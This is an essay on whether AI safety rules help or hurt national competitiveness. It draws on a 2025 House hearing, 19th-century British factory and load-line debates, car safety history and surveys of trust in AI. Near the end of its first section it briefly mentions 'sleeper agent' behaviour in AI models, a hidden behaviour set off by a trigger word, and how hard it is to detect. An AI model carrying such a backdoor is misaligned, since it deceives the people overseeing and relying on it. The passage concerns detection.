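# How legislators argue that safety rules strengthen national competitiveness, and where those arguments fail

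## What legislators claim, and how the claim can be tested

Many legislators who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) argue that safety rules strengthen national competitiveness, or at least do not harm it. This argument, which can be called the compatibility claim, answers an objection they usually meet early, that rules will slow their own country's firms while foreign firms press ahead. A safety rule is a binding requirement meant to prevent harm, such as testing, licensing, disclosure or a technical standard. Members of the British Parliament fought over the same claim in the 1830s, when the rules concerned working hours in factories.

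A US House of Representatives hearing on 25 June 2025 took up the dispute over whether safety weakens competitiveness. Three witnesses had come to explain why American AI should lead the world. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has the full exchange. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, began by citing a point from Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank: the United States becomes more likely to lose the competition if it slows its momentum. Johnson then told Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, that "safety and speed are conflicting values" and that putting one first means getting less of the other. He asked Clark how large the risk was that getting safety right would hurt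 the country's ability to win the race.

Clark answered by comparing AI to cars. People buy cars, he said, because they know that seat belts and airbags will protect them in a crash. Safety innovation had enlarged the car market, and American firms competed on it. He argued that the same would be true of AI, where Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off. More reliable technology would enlarge the market and make American platforms more attractive than Chinese ones, so safety was a way to extend the country's existing dominance.

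"I want to believe you are right," Johnson replied, adding that Clark was an expert and he was not. He agreed that the country had to get safety right, and he did not want to call the matter a zero-sum game. But he said that resources were scarce and the race was urgent, and he asked Mahnken whether prioritising safety "to too great a degree" could inhibit speed. Mahnken said "Absolutely" twice. He was more worried that Americans would get too caught up in everything that might go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

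Johnson's second question allowed almost only one answer, since too much of anything does harm by definition. Clark's answer was also incomplete, because he described features that firms build and sell and never mentioned a rule. Later in the hearing, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked him whether some high-risk AI applications should have to pass verification by an outside party. Clark said that the question illustrated the difficulty of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible, and that it was too early to decide. He had not seen this trade-off in products, but he acknowledged it when asked about a legal requirement.

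### Two meanings of competitiveness

Johnson had asked about winning a race, but Clark replied mainly about the size of a market. Market competitiveness is how well a country's firms sell, grow and innovate, and several countries can improve theirs at once. Relative lead is how far one country is ahead of a named rival, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

A country's sales and its lead over a rival can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that firms in country A sell AI services worth $100 billion a year and firms in country B sell $80 billion. Country A makes safety tests compulsory. Hospitals and banks that had held back start to buy, and A's sales rise to $110 billion. But A has published its test methods, so firms in B run the same tests cheaply and win more of these cautious customers than A's firms do. Suppose instead that A bans the export of its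 advanced chips to B. A's chip-makers lose customers, and B's AI firms lose far more.

| | A's sales ($bn) | B's sales ($bn) | A's lead ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A requires safety tests | 110 | 95 | 15 |
| A bans chip exports to B | 95 | 65 | 30 |

The testing rule makes A richer but shrinks its lead. The lead also shrinks as a ratio, from 1.25 times B's sales to 1.16 times. The export ban makes A poorer but widens its lead. In general, if a rule changes A's sales by *a* and B's by *b*, A's market competitiveness improves whenever *a* is greater than zero, but its lead grows only when *a* is greater than *b*.

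Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the third witness in June 2025, made the same point without the arithmetic. He told the committee that a race with China depends on each country's relative velocity, and that the United States could both speed up and slow China down. A lead can be measured in time as well as in sales. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), his written statement for the hearing, reports that in Anthropic's own tests, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were each about six months behind the best American systems when they came out. Evidence that a rule helped an industry to grow therefore leaves Johnson's question open. Speakers who name a rival shift the debate towards who is ahead, and this is now routine in Washington. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats both invoke the race with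 China to support very different policies.

### Where legislators get their arguments

In a floor debate, members of a legislature address one another in the full chamber, and witnesses never testify. In a hearing, committee members question outside witnesses. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, list four purposes for hearings in the US Congress: to gather information and opinion on legislation, to oversee government agencies, to investigate events and, in the Senate, to consider the president's nominees. Witnesses also submit written testimony, which is usually longer and more careful than what they say aloud. Both go into the hearing record. The printed record of a House hearing on AI regulation on 21 May 2025 runs past 200 pages and includes prepared statements, documents that members added and the witnesses' answers to questions sent afterwards. Parts of a record can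 differ a good deal. Clark's written testimony doesn't mention cars, and he made the car analogy that was central to his case only in reply to Johnson.

The committee's chair makes the final decision on who testifies, although since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. A committee may want a range of views or only one. Ban and colleagues classified the affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Government officials made up 25 percent. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together supplied about 17 percent, universities and think tanks 8 percent, and labour unions 2 percent. The researchers also measured the share of words associated with analysis in each witness's testimony. The share was highest for officials and researchers and lowest for private citizens and religious groups, but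 the gap was modest, at about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923.

Members of Congress are short of time, and a witness who offers a clear argument with a memorable example saves them work. The same witnesses return with the same argument. A fellow of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, testified at three House hearings on AI between April and June 2025, and at two of them he urged Congress to hold back state AI laws so that the country could stay ahead of China. Lobbyists also make their case to the same members outside hearings. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

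Some witnesses' companies could profit from the policies they recommend. In written testimony, Clark asked for stronger export controls, more federal capacity to test AI models, and direct purchasing between government agencies and AI companies. He also asked for a programme that would in effect give every government worker an AI assistant, a product that Anthropic makes. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him about conflicts of interest, but she was concerned with his colleagues' links to the Biden administration and a philanthropic foundation, not the company's sales. A commercial interest is a reason to check a witness's argument against evidence from other sources, though it does not make the argument wrong.

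### The five arguments

Speakers who make the compatibility claim rely on five arguments:

1. Safe products win customers, because buyers trust what someone has tested and will buy more of it.
2. One accident would set back a whole industry, because the public and the government punish every firm for one firm's failure.
3. Strict rules make firms innovate, and the improvements sometimes repay the cost of compliance (the Porter hypothesis, after the economist Michael Porter).
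4. The first country to regulate sets the world's rules, and its own firms already comply when others adopt them.
5. One clear national rule attracts investment, because companies prefer a single known requirement to many uncertain ones.

Most of these arguments came up on 25 June 2025. Clark made the first with his car example and again near the end, when he said that safety standards developed with the US government would lead foreign customers to "buy American". Beall made the second. He said that a hands-off approach to nuclear energy had potentially led to an accident and then to a massive regulatory overcorrection, leaving the country without the nuclear power its AI companies needed. Clark agreed that an accident in a legal vacuum would bring extreme overregulation. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, made the fourth when he warned that the Chinese company Zhipu meant to lock Chinese systems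 and standards into emerging markets before the West arrived. The fifth came up when Darin LaHood of Illinois asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Beall answered that thousands of state bills would slow the country down, and that he would ideally have federal guardrails together with pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

Only the Porter hypothesis was nearly absent. Clark's remark about innovation in car safety comes close, but he credited firms and not regulators.

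Committee members also spent much of the morning on security. The chairman, John Moolenaar, promoted a bill that would require location verification on advanced AI chips so that the government could detect diversion to China. Supporters of such measures argue that protecting chips and models keeps the national lead. This differs from the five arguments because they do not promise a larger market.

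### What studies of the record have found

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the closest study of AI hearings. It covers the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then used thematic analysis, marking passages of one to six lines, grouping them into themes and writing memos on the assumptions behind them.

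Three shared beliefs emerged: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values. Senators often repeated the first without the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". On regulation, the industry's witnesses mostly made the weak form of the compatibility claim, that a well-made rule does no damage. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked for "precision regulation" that would reduce risks without hindering innovation.

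Leach concludes that the industry shaped how senators understood AI, but her evidence for this is thinner. She presents Senator Cory Booker's remark that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle as an echo of a witness from the chip-maker Nvidia, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the witness at the third. Shared phrases may come from a vocabulary that both senators and industry already use. Leach also writes that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants, while her appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them from the technology industry alone. The themes are one reader's interpretation, illustrated with selected quotations, so they show that a belief was present but not how common it was.

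Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant 97.8 percent of the time. Competitiveness and innovation was the largest topic among passages that presented AI as an opportunity, at 37.8 percent. Among calls to regulate or restrict AI, 23.7 percent fell under a topic the researchers named "innovation-compatible regulation". This comes closest to measuring the compatibility claim across countries, but it is a loose measure because it leaves out every speech on AI that did not touch on work. The topics also came from automatic grouping of summaries, and Chueri and Törnberg treat them as aids to interpretation, not validated categories.

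*C-QUERI* (2025) is a larger collection, with questions and answers from 16,130 congressional hearings over about twenty years. Its compilers warn that official transcripts can appear after long delays and that the accompanying data sometimes miss members or witnesses. The transcripts also contain errors. The one from 25 June 2025 prints an answer that is plainly Beall's under Johnson's name.

Hearing records are good enough to identify recurring arguments, but a handful of hearings is too few to establish how often each one recurs. The five arguments above are not ranked by frequency.

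### Testing an argument

An argument for safety rules can be wrong about the evidence, or it can fail to persuade the legislators and the public who hear it. Clark's answer did not persuade them. Johnson took his question to another witness, and Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* printed that question with Mahnken's reply directly after it and no mention of cars. This has no bearing on whether Clark was right. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, argues that for the moment he largely was, because businesses want models they can trust, though delaying a release for checks has drawbacks and harder trade-offs lie ahead. Mahnken's remark about China went unchallenged in both the hearing and the news report, although he had offered it only as a suspicion.

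A reader can test an argument by identifying the steps it depends on and checking the evidence for each, since all of them must hold. Clark's argument requires that buyers can tell a safer AI system from a less safe one and that they buy more because of the added safety. A rule must have produced that safety, because if firms made their systems safer without one, the example supports leaving them alone. The extra sales must go to domestic firms, and if the goal is a lead over a rival, the rival must gain less.

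The next step is to identify the industry whose history is closest to the case (cars, medicines, nuclear power, aviation, food, finance, data protection or satellites) and check what researchers measured there. A count of lives saved does not measure exports, and a count of patents does not measure a lead over a named country.

The finding may not carry over to AI, because buyers of AI have much less evidence of safety than buyers of cars. An inspector can crash a car into a wall and see what happens to the dummy. Clark told the committee that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single outside model for a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour that a trigger word sets off, and that such behaviour is very hard to find.

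## Factory hours and ship loading in the British Parliament, 1833–1906

In June 2025, Thomas Mahnken worried that a country preoccupied with possible harms would lose ground to one that was not. Mill-owners raised the same worry in the British Parliament of the 1830s against limits on working hours, and shipowners raised it a generation later against limits on how much cargo a ship could carry. Supporters of both limits answered with early forms of the compatibility claim. Parliament passed the limits, so it is possible to see what happened to the two industries afterwards.

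### Senior's last hour

The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited workers aged thirteen to seventeen to twelve hours a day. Campaigners wanted a ten-hour limit. In 1837 Nassau Senior, professor of political economy at Oxford, argued against them in public letters to the minister in charge of trade. In *Senior's 'last hour'*, the economic historian DeLong (2018) summarises Senior's conclusion that the existing law did harm and that a ten-hour law would destroy substantial parts of the British cotton industry.

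In *Letters on the Factory Act*, Senior imagined a mill-owner who had invested £100,000, with £80,000 in the building and machinery and £20,000 in raw cotton and wages. The mill ran for an average of eleven and a half hours a day and produced goods worth £115,000 a year. Senior divided the day into 23 half-hours, each accounting for £5,000 of the annual output. The first twenty replaced the £100,000, the next paid for wear and tear, and the last two produced the net profit of £10,000. He concluded that cutting the last hour would eliminate the whole net profit. He assumed that prices would stay the same, a fair assumption for mills competing with foreign rivals abroad.

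Senior's figures are consistent if the owner spends and recovers the £20,000 five times a year, so that a year's cotton and wages cost £100,000. But he reduced sales for the shorter day and left spending unchanged, although a mill that runs for an hour less spins less cotton and so buys less. The third column of the table corrects this by letting both cotton and wages fall with output. The fourth instead assumes that wages make up a quarter of the £100,000 (an invented share) and that the owner pays the same wages for the shorter day.

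| £ a year | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, Senior | 10½ hours, cotton and wages fall | 10½ hours, only cotton falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 115,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Cotton and wages | 100,000 | 100,000 | 91,300 | 93,500 |
| Wear and tear | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Net profit | 10,000 | 0 | 8,700 | 6,500 |

If cotton and wage costs are proportional to output, a mill that runs *h* hours a day makes a net profit of 15,000 × *h*/11.5 − 5,000 pounds, which reaches zero at about three hours and fifty minutes. Senior evidently knew that a longer day needed more cotton, because he allowed about £2,600 of extra working capital for a thirteen-hour day. But he never subtracted the cost of the extra cotton from the extra sales, so he told his readers that thirteen hours would more than double the net profit. The corrected gain is about a fifth.

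Even with this correction, shorter hours cost the owner between an eighth and a third of his profit in these examples, unless his workers produce more in each remaining hour.

Marx devoted a mocking section of *Capital Volume One* to Senior's "last hour" argument and alleged that Manchester manufacturers had supplied him with his case. The argument spread despite its bad arithmetic. The Spectator set out the analysis in June 1837, and The Peel Web's *Hours of Work*, a history teaching page, credits Senior's ideas with holding back factory legislation. Parliament did not pass the Ten Hours Act until 1847, though nobody can say how many votes the argument changed.

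### Macaulay's reply

By 1846 the law limited women as well as young people to twelve hours' work a day. *The Factories Bill*, in Hansard's record of parliamentary debates, describes a new bill that would have cut the limit to eleven hours that August and ten a year later. When the Commons debated the bill on 22 May, Lord Morpeth said the working week was 72 to 90 hours in Prussia, 72 in Saxony and 94 in Berne, while England's would fall to 59. He doubted that English strength or skill could make up so large a gap, since most of the work in a mill depended on the speed of the machinery.

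Thomas Babington Macaulay, the historian and member for Edinburgh, spoke next. In Hansard, he begins his economic case with the failure of earlier predictions. Thirty years before, he said, children of eight had commonly worked fifteen hours a day. When Parliament cut the hours, opponents predicted the ruin of the cotton trade in the same words they were using now, and they were wrong. Another supporter, George Bankes, had already told the House that mills were using five times as much raw cotton as in 1819. This record was a good reply to anyone who thought that every limit brings disaster, but a weaker one to Henry Ward of Sheffield, who had pointed out that in 1815 England had the markets of the world to itself and could afford to be generous.

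Macaulay's main argument concerned rest. Suppose, he said, that Parliament had abolished Sunday in 1546 to get ahead of other manufacturing nations. By simple arithmetic the country would have gained a sixth more labour, and he believed that it would have ended up poorer. He granted that a man makes less in eleven hours than in twelve. His claim was about a whole society over many years, in which exhausted children grow into weak and ignorant adults. He added that working men had invented much of the machinery that let Britain undersell Indian weavers in their own bazaars, and that men reduced to machines themselves would invent nothing. (Hansard has him crediting Samuel Crompton with the loom. Crompton's invention was a spinning machine, the mule.)

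Macaulay then answered opponents who had warned of Germans who worked seventeen hours a day. He said Britain would never lose its commercial prosperity to "such a race of dwarfs as these". He had heard that German authorities could not find one man among these workers tall enough to be a soldier. If long hours stunted the rival's workforce, they made the rival weaker. The argument also flattered Britain, and it allowed him to pass over Morpeth's remark about machinery, which runs as fast for a tired worker as for a rested one.

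Even so, he would not vote for a limit below eleven hours. He compared Parliament to a doctor who is sure of the disease and the remedy but not of the dose, and he feared that cutting hours too far would lower wages and provoke a reaction against the whole policy. The House rejected the bill that night by 203 votes to 193. It passed a ten-hour bill the following year, when the cotton trade was in a slump and many mills were already on short time, so the lost hours seemed a smaller sacrifice.

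### The cotton trade after 1847

The ruin that Senior predicted did not happen. British mills used about 600 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the mid-1840s and more than a billion in 1860. Over the same period, annual exports of cotton cloth rose from just over a billion yards to well over two and a half billion.

These figures refute the claim that a ten-hour day would destroy the industry, but they cannot show that rest made it grow, because too much else changed at once. Days before Macaulay spoke, the Commons had sent the Lords a bill to repeal the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain, and he himself expected cheaper food to give the country a very great advantage over foreign competitors. Machines ran faster and overseas demand grew. The limit also had a loophole, as Ward had warned: owners could work women and young people in relays to keep the men at their machines for twelve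 hours, and some did. Parliament closed the loophole in 1850 by settling on a slightly longer weekday of ten and a half hours.

A better test would compare similar mills that worked different hours. Morpeth said that some towns had both kinds of mill, but he used them only to show that the men preferred long hours on full wages. Jeans opens *Factory Act Legislation*, an essay that won the University of Manchester's Cobden Prize in 1891, by warning that a precise account would need technical knowledge of every large industry the Acts had touched. British output alone does not measure Britain's lead over Germany, which Morpeth had asked about.

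### The line on the ship's side

The second case concerns a ship's freeboard, the height of its side between the water and the deck. An owner who loads more cargo earns more, but the ship sits lower and takes on more water in a storm. In the 1870s Samuel Plimsoll, member for Derby, campaigned for a legal limit on loading. His opponents replied that the industry would become less competitive with foreign fleets, according to Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line*, a seafarers' union history. A royal commission also declined to recommend a fixed line based on the depth of the hold. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 required British ships to carry a mark on the side but let each owner decide where to put it. Parliament did not give legal force to official tables fixing the mark's height until 1890.

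British shipping did not collapse either. On 20 March 1906 David Lloyd George, as President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that deaths in the merchant fleet had fallen from 4,171 in 1874 to 1,113 in 1904. He gave much of the credit to the change from sail to steam (Hansard, 1906). Tonnage had almost doubled since 1870, and British ships carried 54 percent of the world's sea trade. As with cotton, the figures do not show what caused the growth.

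### Why Britain eased the limit in 1906

When Lloyd George introduced a bill to hold foreign ships in British ports to the British load line, he did not mention that he had signed a departmental minute nineteen days earlier making the line less strict. Havelock Wilson, the seamen's leader, raised the minute and complained that shipowners had now had "two goes at the load line" within five years without a debate in the House. Lloyd George later confirmed in Hansard's *Freeboard on Cargo Ships* (1906) that certain modern ships could load six to twelve inches deeper.

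Contemporaries disputed whether the Board of Trade had acted because of foreign competition. In June 1907 Lord Muskerry, who spoke for merchant officers, quoted to the Lords a shipping newspaper's claim that Britain, having failed to bring the Germans up to its standard, had gone down to theirs. The Marquess of Salisbury replied that he had no ground for agreeing (Hansard, 1907). Ministers held to an engineering explanation. Sydney Buxton, a later President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that the Board had acted because ships had become stronger and more seaworthy (Hansard, 1912).

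Marine Review (1921), a Cleveland trade journal with less at stake, gives the best account of the sequence. It reports that Germany adopted its own freeboard rules in 1903. These were in effect the British tables of 1885 updated for stronger ships, and they let some types load considerably deeper. This strengthened the case of British critics who already wanted a revision. The two governments could not accept each other's certificates while their tables differed so much, so the Board of Trade called a conference. The new British tables added an estimated million tons of carrying capacity.

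So Britain eased its load limits because of a foreign rival's rules, at almost the same time as it extended those limits to foreign ships. This is compatible with the ministers' explanation, since the Germans had also been responding to better shipbuilding, but it does not fit Muskerry's picture of a plain surrender. One member, Thomas Cairns, knew of a 5,000-ton ship that could carry 200 tons less after its sale to German owners than under the British rule. In 1908 Germany in turn adopted the British requirement for extra freeboard in the North Atlantic winter.

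The safety record moderately supports the easing of the load line rules. Muskerry emphasized the loss of the *Manningtree*, which sank soon after its owners moved its load mark, carrying 95 tons more cargo than before. But Marine Review reports that a committee appointed in 1913 studied seven years of casualties and found no basis for the charge that the change had caused a considerable rise in losses, although decks were wetter. Seamen had no representative on the committee. The Board of Trade had not consulted captains or crews in 1906 either, when the government told the Lords that these men would not be competent to advise on so technical a subject.

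### Binding the rival too

A government whose safety rule puts its own firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors can repeal the rule, relax it, or make foreigners obey it too. In March 1906 Britain relaxed its load line rule and extended it to foreign ships. The central clause of the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1906* (Irish Statute Book, 1906) applied the British load line to all foreign ships "while they are within any port in the United Kingdom". The government could exempt ships whose own country had equivalent rules.

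The law already allowed officials to detain an overloaded foreign ship that had taken on cargo in a British port. They seldom dared, because the ship had no load line marked on its side and the Board of Trade had to pay damages if it was wrong. Lloyd George also complained that British owners sold worn-out ships abroad, and that these came back to compete against them. Of the 422,000 tons of British steamers sold to foreign owners in the previous year, 78 percent had been built before 1895.

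George Wyndham, a Conservative, ironically welcomed the bill as a first step away from free trade. He asked why, if foreign ships had to meet British standards, the same should not apply to the foreign railways that brought goods to them, with their short platforms. Lloyd George answered that those railways did not run in Britain. The limited reach of British law also caused the fiercest argument over the bill. A steamer rises in the water as it burns coal, so one that left America overloaded could reach Liverpool with its load mark above the water. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative who had chaired the inquiry behind the bill, calculated that this let a foreign ship carry 400 tons more grain than a British one. Nearly all the freight charged on the extra grain was profit.

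A Commons committee had voted to punish foreign ships on arrival if they had been overloaded outside British jurisdiction. The government reversed this in October 1906, and Hansard's *Merchant Shipping Acts Amendment (No. 2)* records its reasons. The Solicitor-General, William Robson, said that no country could punish foreigners for what they did outside its jurisdiction, and that nobody could prove how deep a ship had sat in the water on the far side of an ocean. Lloyd George feared retaliation against British ships. Shipowners complained that foreigners had enjoyed an enormous advantage for years, but Robson wondered how British shipping had remained supreme if that were true.

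Equal treatment had helped to win the industry over, and shipowners felt cheated when they got only part of it. In the final debate, recorded in Hansard's *Merchant Shipping Bill*, Robert Ropner, a shipowner and member for Stockton, said that shipowners would never have accepted the bill's other costs, such as a minimum food scale for crews, had they known this would happen. Austin Taylor, another shipowner, thought Ropner had missed the purpose of the clause, which Taylor had always understood as a way to raise safety standards abroad rather than a favour to British firms.

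Britain could apply its load line to foreign ships because they had to enter its ports to reach its customers, and access to those customers was worth painting a mark and carrying slightly less cargo. Officials could also check the mark from the quay. The rule did not work where officials could not see the overloading, which is why the coal loophole survived, or where ships did not have to enter a British port. On voyages between two foreign ports, British ships had to respect the limit and their foreign rivals did not, and Lloyd George said that many British ships worked such routes and hardly ever came home. Britain also had the largest fleet, so it had the most to lose if other countries retaliated.

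Parliament could apply its load line to foreign ships in British ports, but it had no similar remedy for the mills. Nobody could tell from a bale of Saxon cloth whether the spinner had worked ten hours or seventeen, and British and Saxon cloth also competed in markets where Parliament had no power. Parliament could limit hours in Lancashire and hope that Macaulay was right that rest made workers more productive. The British load line also had limited reach. Unlike modern rules that firms choose to follow worldwide, it stopped applying to a foreign ship once the ship left port. In 1907 Salisbury urged the Foreign Office to seek a single line by treaty, and governments signed the first international load-line convention in 1930.

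## The argument that safe products win customers

Cloth buyers could not see a mill's working hours, so a mill that kept to the legal limit could not charge more. The trust argument assumes buyers are better informed. Its supporters reason that a rule makes a product safer, buyers notice and come to trust the product, they buy more of it, and the extra sales go to domestic rather than foreign firms. Jack Clark relied on most of this reasoning when he compared AI with cars in June 2025.

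### Who makes the argument

On 18 October 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made most of this argument in one sentence. She told a hearing that early laws would secure public trust in AI, and that this trust would keep future innovation in the United States (Miller 2023, in *Transcript*). The law she had in mind was a national data privacy standard. Victoria Espinel, who heads the software trade association BSA, told the same hearing that protecting personal data was a key part of building customer trust.

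Canadian ministers made this argument for a bill on AI itself. Part 3 of Bill C-27, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have placed duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, opened the study of the bill by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 26 September 2023. He said that passing the act would make Canadian AI "synonymous with safe AI around the world" (*Evidence*, the committee's official transcript, 2023). Elissa Strome, who directed Canada's national AI strategy at a research institute, told the committee on 5 February 2024 that regulation would enhance innovation and help Canadian products compete abroad (*Evidence*, 2024).

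The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, but people kept making the argument. On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, told the industry committee that "Trust is what will make adoption possible". He said the aim was to raise the share of Canadian businesses that use AI from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 (*Evidence*, 2026). Four months earlier a witness had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research (2026) that Canada need not out-scale the United States or China, because it could outperform them in trusted, regulated deployment. The witness was making a claim about market competitiveness, and giving up on leading the two countries in scale.

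European legislators also link trust in AI to its adoption. The first article of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among the law's purposes. British ministers wrote in a 2023 white paper that people who do not trust AI will be reluctant to use it. In Washington, George Whitesides, a California Democrat who is launching a House caucus on AI safety, called safe and controllable AI "the only path to unlocking its full promise", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

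### What happened with cars

Ford tried to sell safety ten years before any federal law required it. It heavily advertised the deep-dish steering wheel and stronger door latches that came standard on its 1956 models, as well as the optional seat belts and padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, though by a smaller margin than the year before, and car executives hastily concluded that safety does not sell.

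In 1966 carmakers asked Congress to let them set their own standards. Congress instead passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set standards for every new car. Henry Ford II complained that some of the proposed standards were technically unfeasible and warned that his company might have to close down. About a decade later he conceded on television that cars would not have become as safe without a federal law. His admission is good evidence for the first step of the trust argument, that a rule makes the product safer, because it ran against his interest.

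Buyers were slower to respond. Arnould and Grabowski noted in *Auto Safety Regulation* (1981) that seat belts were highly effective in preventing death and injury, yet fewer than 20 percent of people in cars wore them. The belts were already in the car and free to use. General Motors offered air bags in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Because so few people wore belts, the government issued a rule requiring automatic belts or air bags from 1982. Carmakers fought the rule, and the Reagan administration withdrew it before it took effect. After the Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal, a new rule took effect in stages, starting with the 1987 models.

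By 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one air bag. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, attributed this growth to buyers' willingness to pay, which rose as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. In one such crash, in Virginia on 12 March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons collided on a blind hilltop at a closing speed of seventy miles an hour. Both drivers, one of them unbelted, walked away with minor injuries. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes it as the first recorded collision in which air bags protected both drivers. Anybody who read about the crash could see what air bags did and whom they protected.

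Mannering and Winston concluded that the market for air bags had generally worked efficiently. That conclusion gives too little weight to the rule then in force, which required carmakers to install either automatic belts or air bags. Buyers' preferences can explain only why so many carmakers chose air bags, the more expensive option.

Demand for a safety feature is also a poor measure of the safety it delivers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire air bags and antilock brakes. The devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested that drivers responded to the added protection by driving faster. The result concerns collisions and injuries, so it does not show whether air bags saved lives in the worst crashes.

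American makers gained no visible advantage over foreign ones from the safety standards. Imports rose from roughly 7 percent of the American car market in 1966 to more than a quarter in 1980. Fuel prices account for much of that rise, so it does not show that the standards hurt American makers. But the standards applied to every car sold in the United States, including Toyotas and Volkswagens. Volvo, the Swedish company that introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, did the most to build a brand on safety.

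The history of car safety poses a problem for the trust argument. If buyers pay for safety, firms will supply it without a rule, as Mannering and Winston thought carmakers had. If buyers do not pay for it, a rule may save lives but will not win customers. Supporters could respond by showing that buyers would pay for safety if they could recognise it. Whether this is true of AI buyers depends on whether rules increase trust and whether trust increases use.

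### Whether rules raise trust in AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, which sells advice on AI governance, paid for part of the work. The researchers used a statistical model to find which factors were associated with trust in AI and acceptance of it. The strongest predictor of trust was the belief that current laws are enough to make AI safe and that governments, companies and universities will use AI in the public's interest.

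In the table, a larger number means a stronger link after the model accounts for the other drivers. The link from trust to acceptance is 0.43. The last column adds each driver's direct link to acceptance to its indirect link through trust. For institutions, this is 0.17 + (0.62 × 0.43) = 0.44.

| Driver | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in laws and institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
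| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

A minister could fairly quote the top row, but it does not measure the effect of passing a law. It combines an opinion about laws with confidence in the organisations that build and use AI, and that confidence is nearly the same as trust in AI. The survey also recorded everyone's answers at a single time, and people who already like AI may assume that the law has it under control.

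Some of the other answers suggest this. Among people with high incomes, 69 percent thought existing AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28 percent of people with low incomes. The high-income group was also less likely to think regulation was necessary at all (54 percent, compared with 72 to 75 percent in the other groups). Opinions on whether regulation was sufficient had barely changed since earlier rounds of the survey, although the EU had adopted its AI Act in the meantime. This is a weak test of the act's effect on opinion, because its first obligations applied only from February 2025, just after the fieldwork ended.

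Safety rules cannot reassure customers who have never heard of them, and many people do not know which rules exist. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca, which republishes Canadian parliamentary proceedings, cited a KPMG survey in which 92 percent of Canadians believed that their country had no AI regulation. The witness then explained that it had a considerable amount.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, disputed this step of the government's reasoning in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024). It wrote that, beyond a minimum baseline of consumer protection, there was little evidence that stronger rules raise trust or use. Its support for this was its own 2018 paper on privacy law and internet use, which is a related subject but not AI. ITIF also accepted the case for a baseline, and the committee was trying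 to decide how much protection that baseline should include for AI.

### Whether trust raises adoption

Use of AI at work has grown while trust in it has fallen. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent. Trust in AI at work declined meaningfully in ten of those countries, including Brazil, where it dropped from 77 to 56 percent. Across all 47 countries in the later survey, 66 percent of people used AI regularly and only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

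Individual employees who trusted AI more also used it more often. The correlation was 0.46, so trust and frequency of use share about a fifth of their variation. The influence may run in either direction, since people who find a tool helpful tend to trust it.

The 27 percent of employees who never used AI at work could choose their reasons from a list. Of these non-users, 58 percent said the tools were not helpful or not needed for their jobs, 14 percent did not know how to use them, and 12 percent did not trust them. Distrust therefore kept about 3 percent of all employees from using AI at work. It was a more common reason in some rich countries, including the United States, Australia and Sweden, where 15 to 20 percent of non-users cited it.

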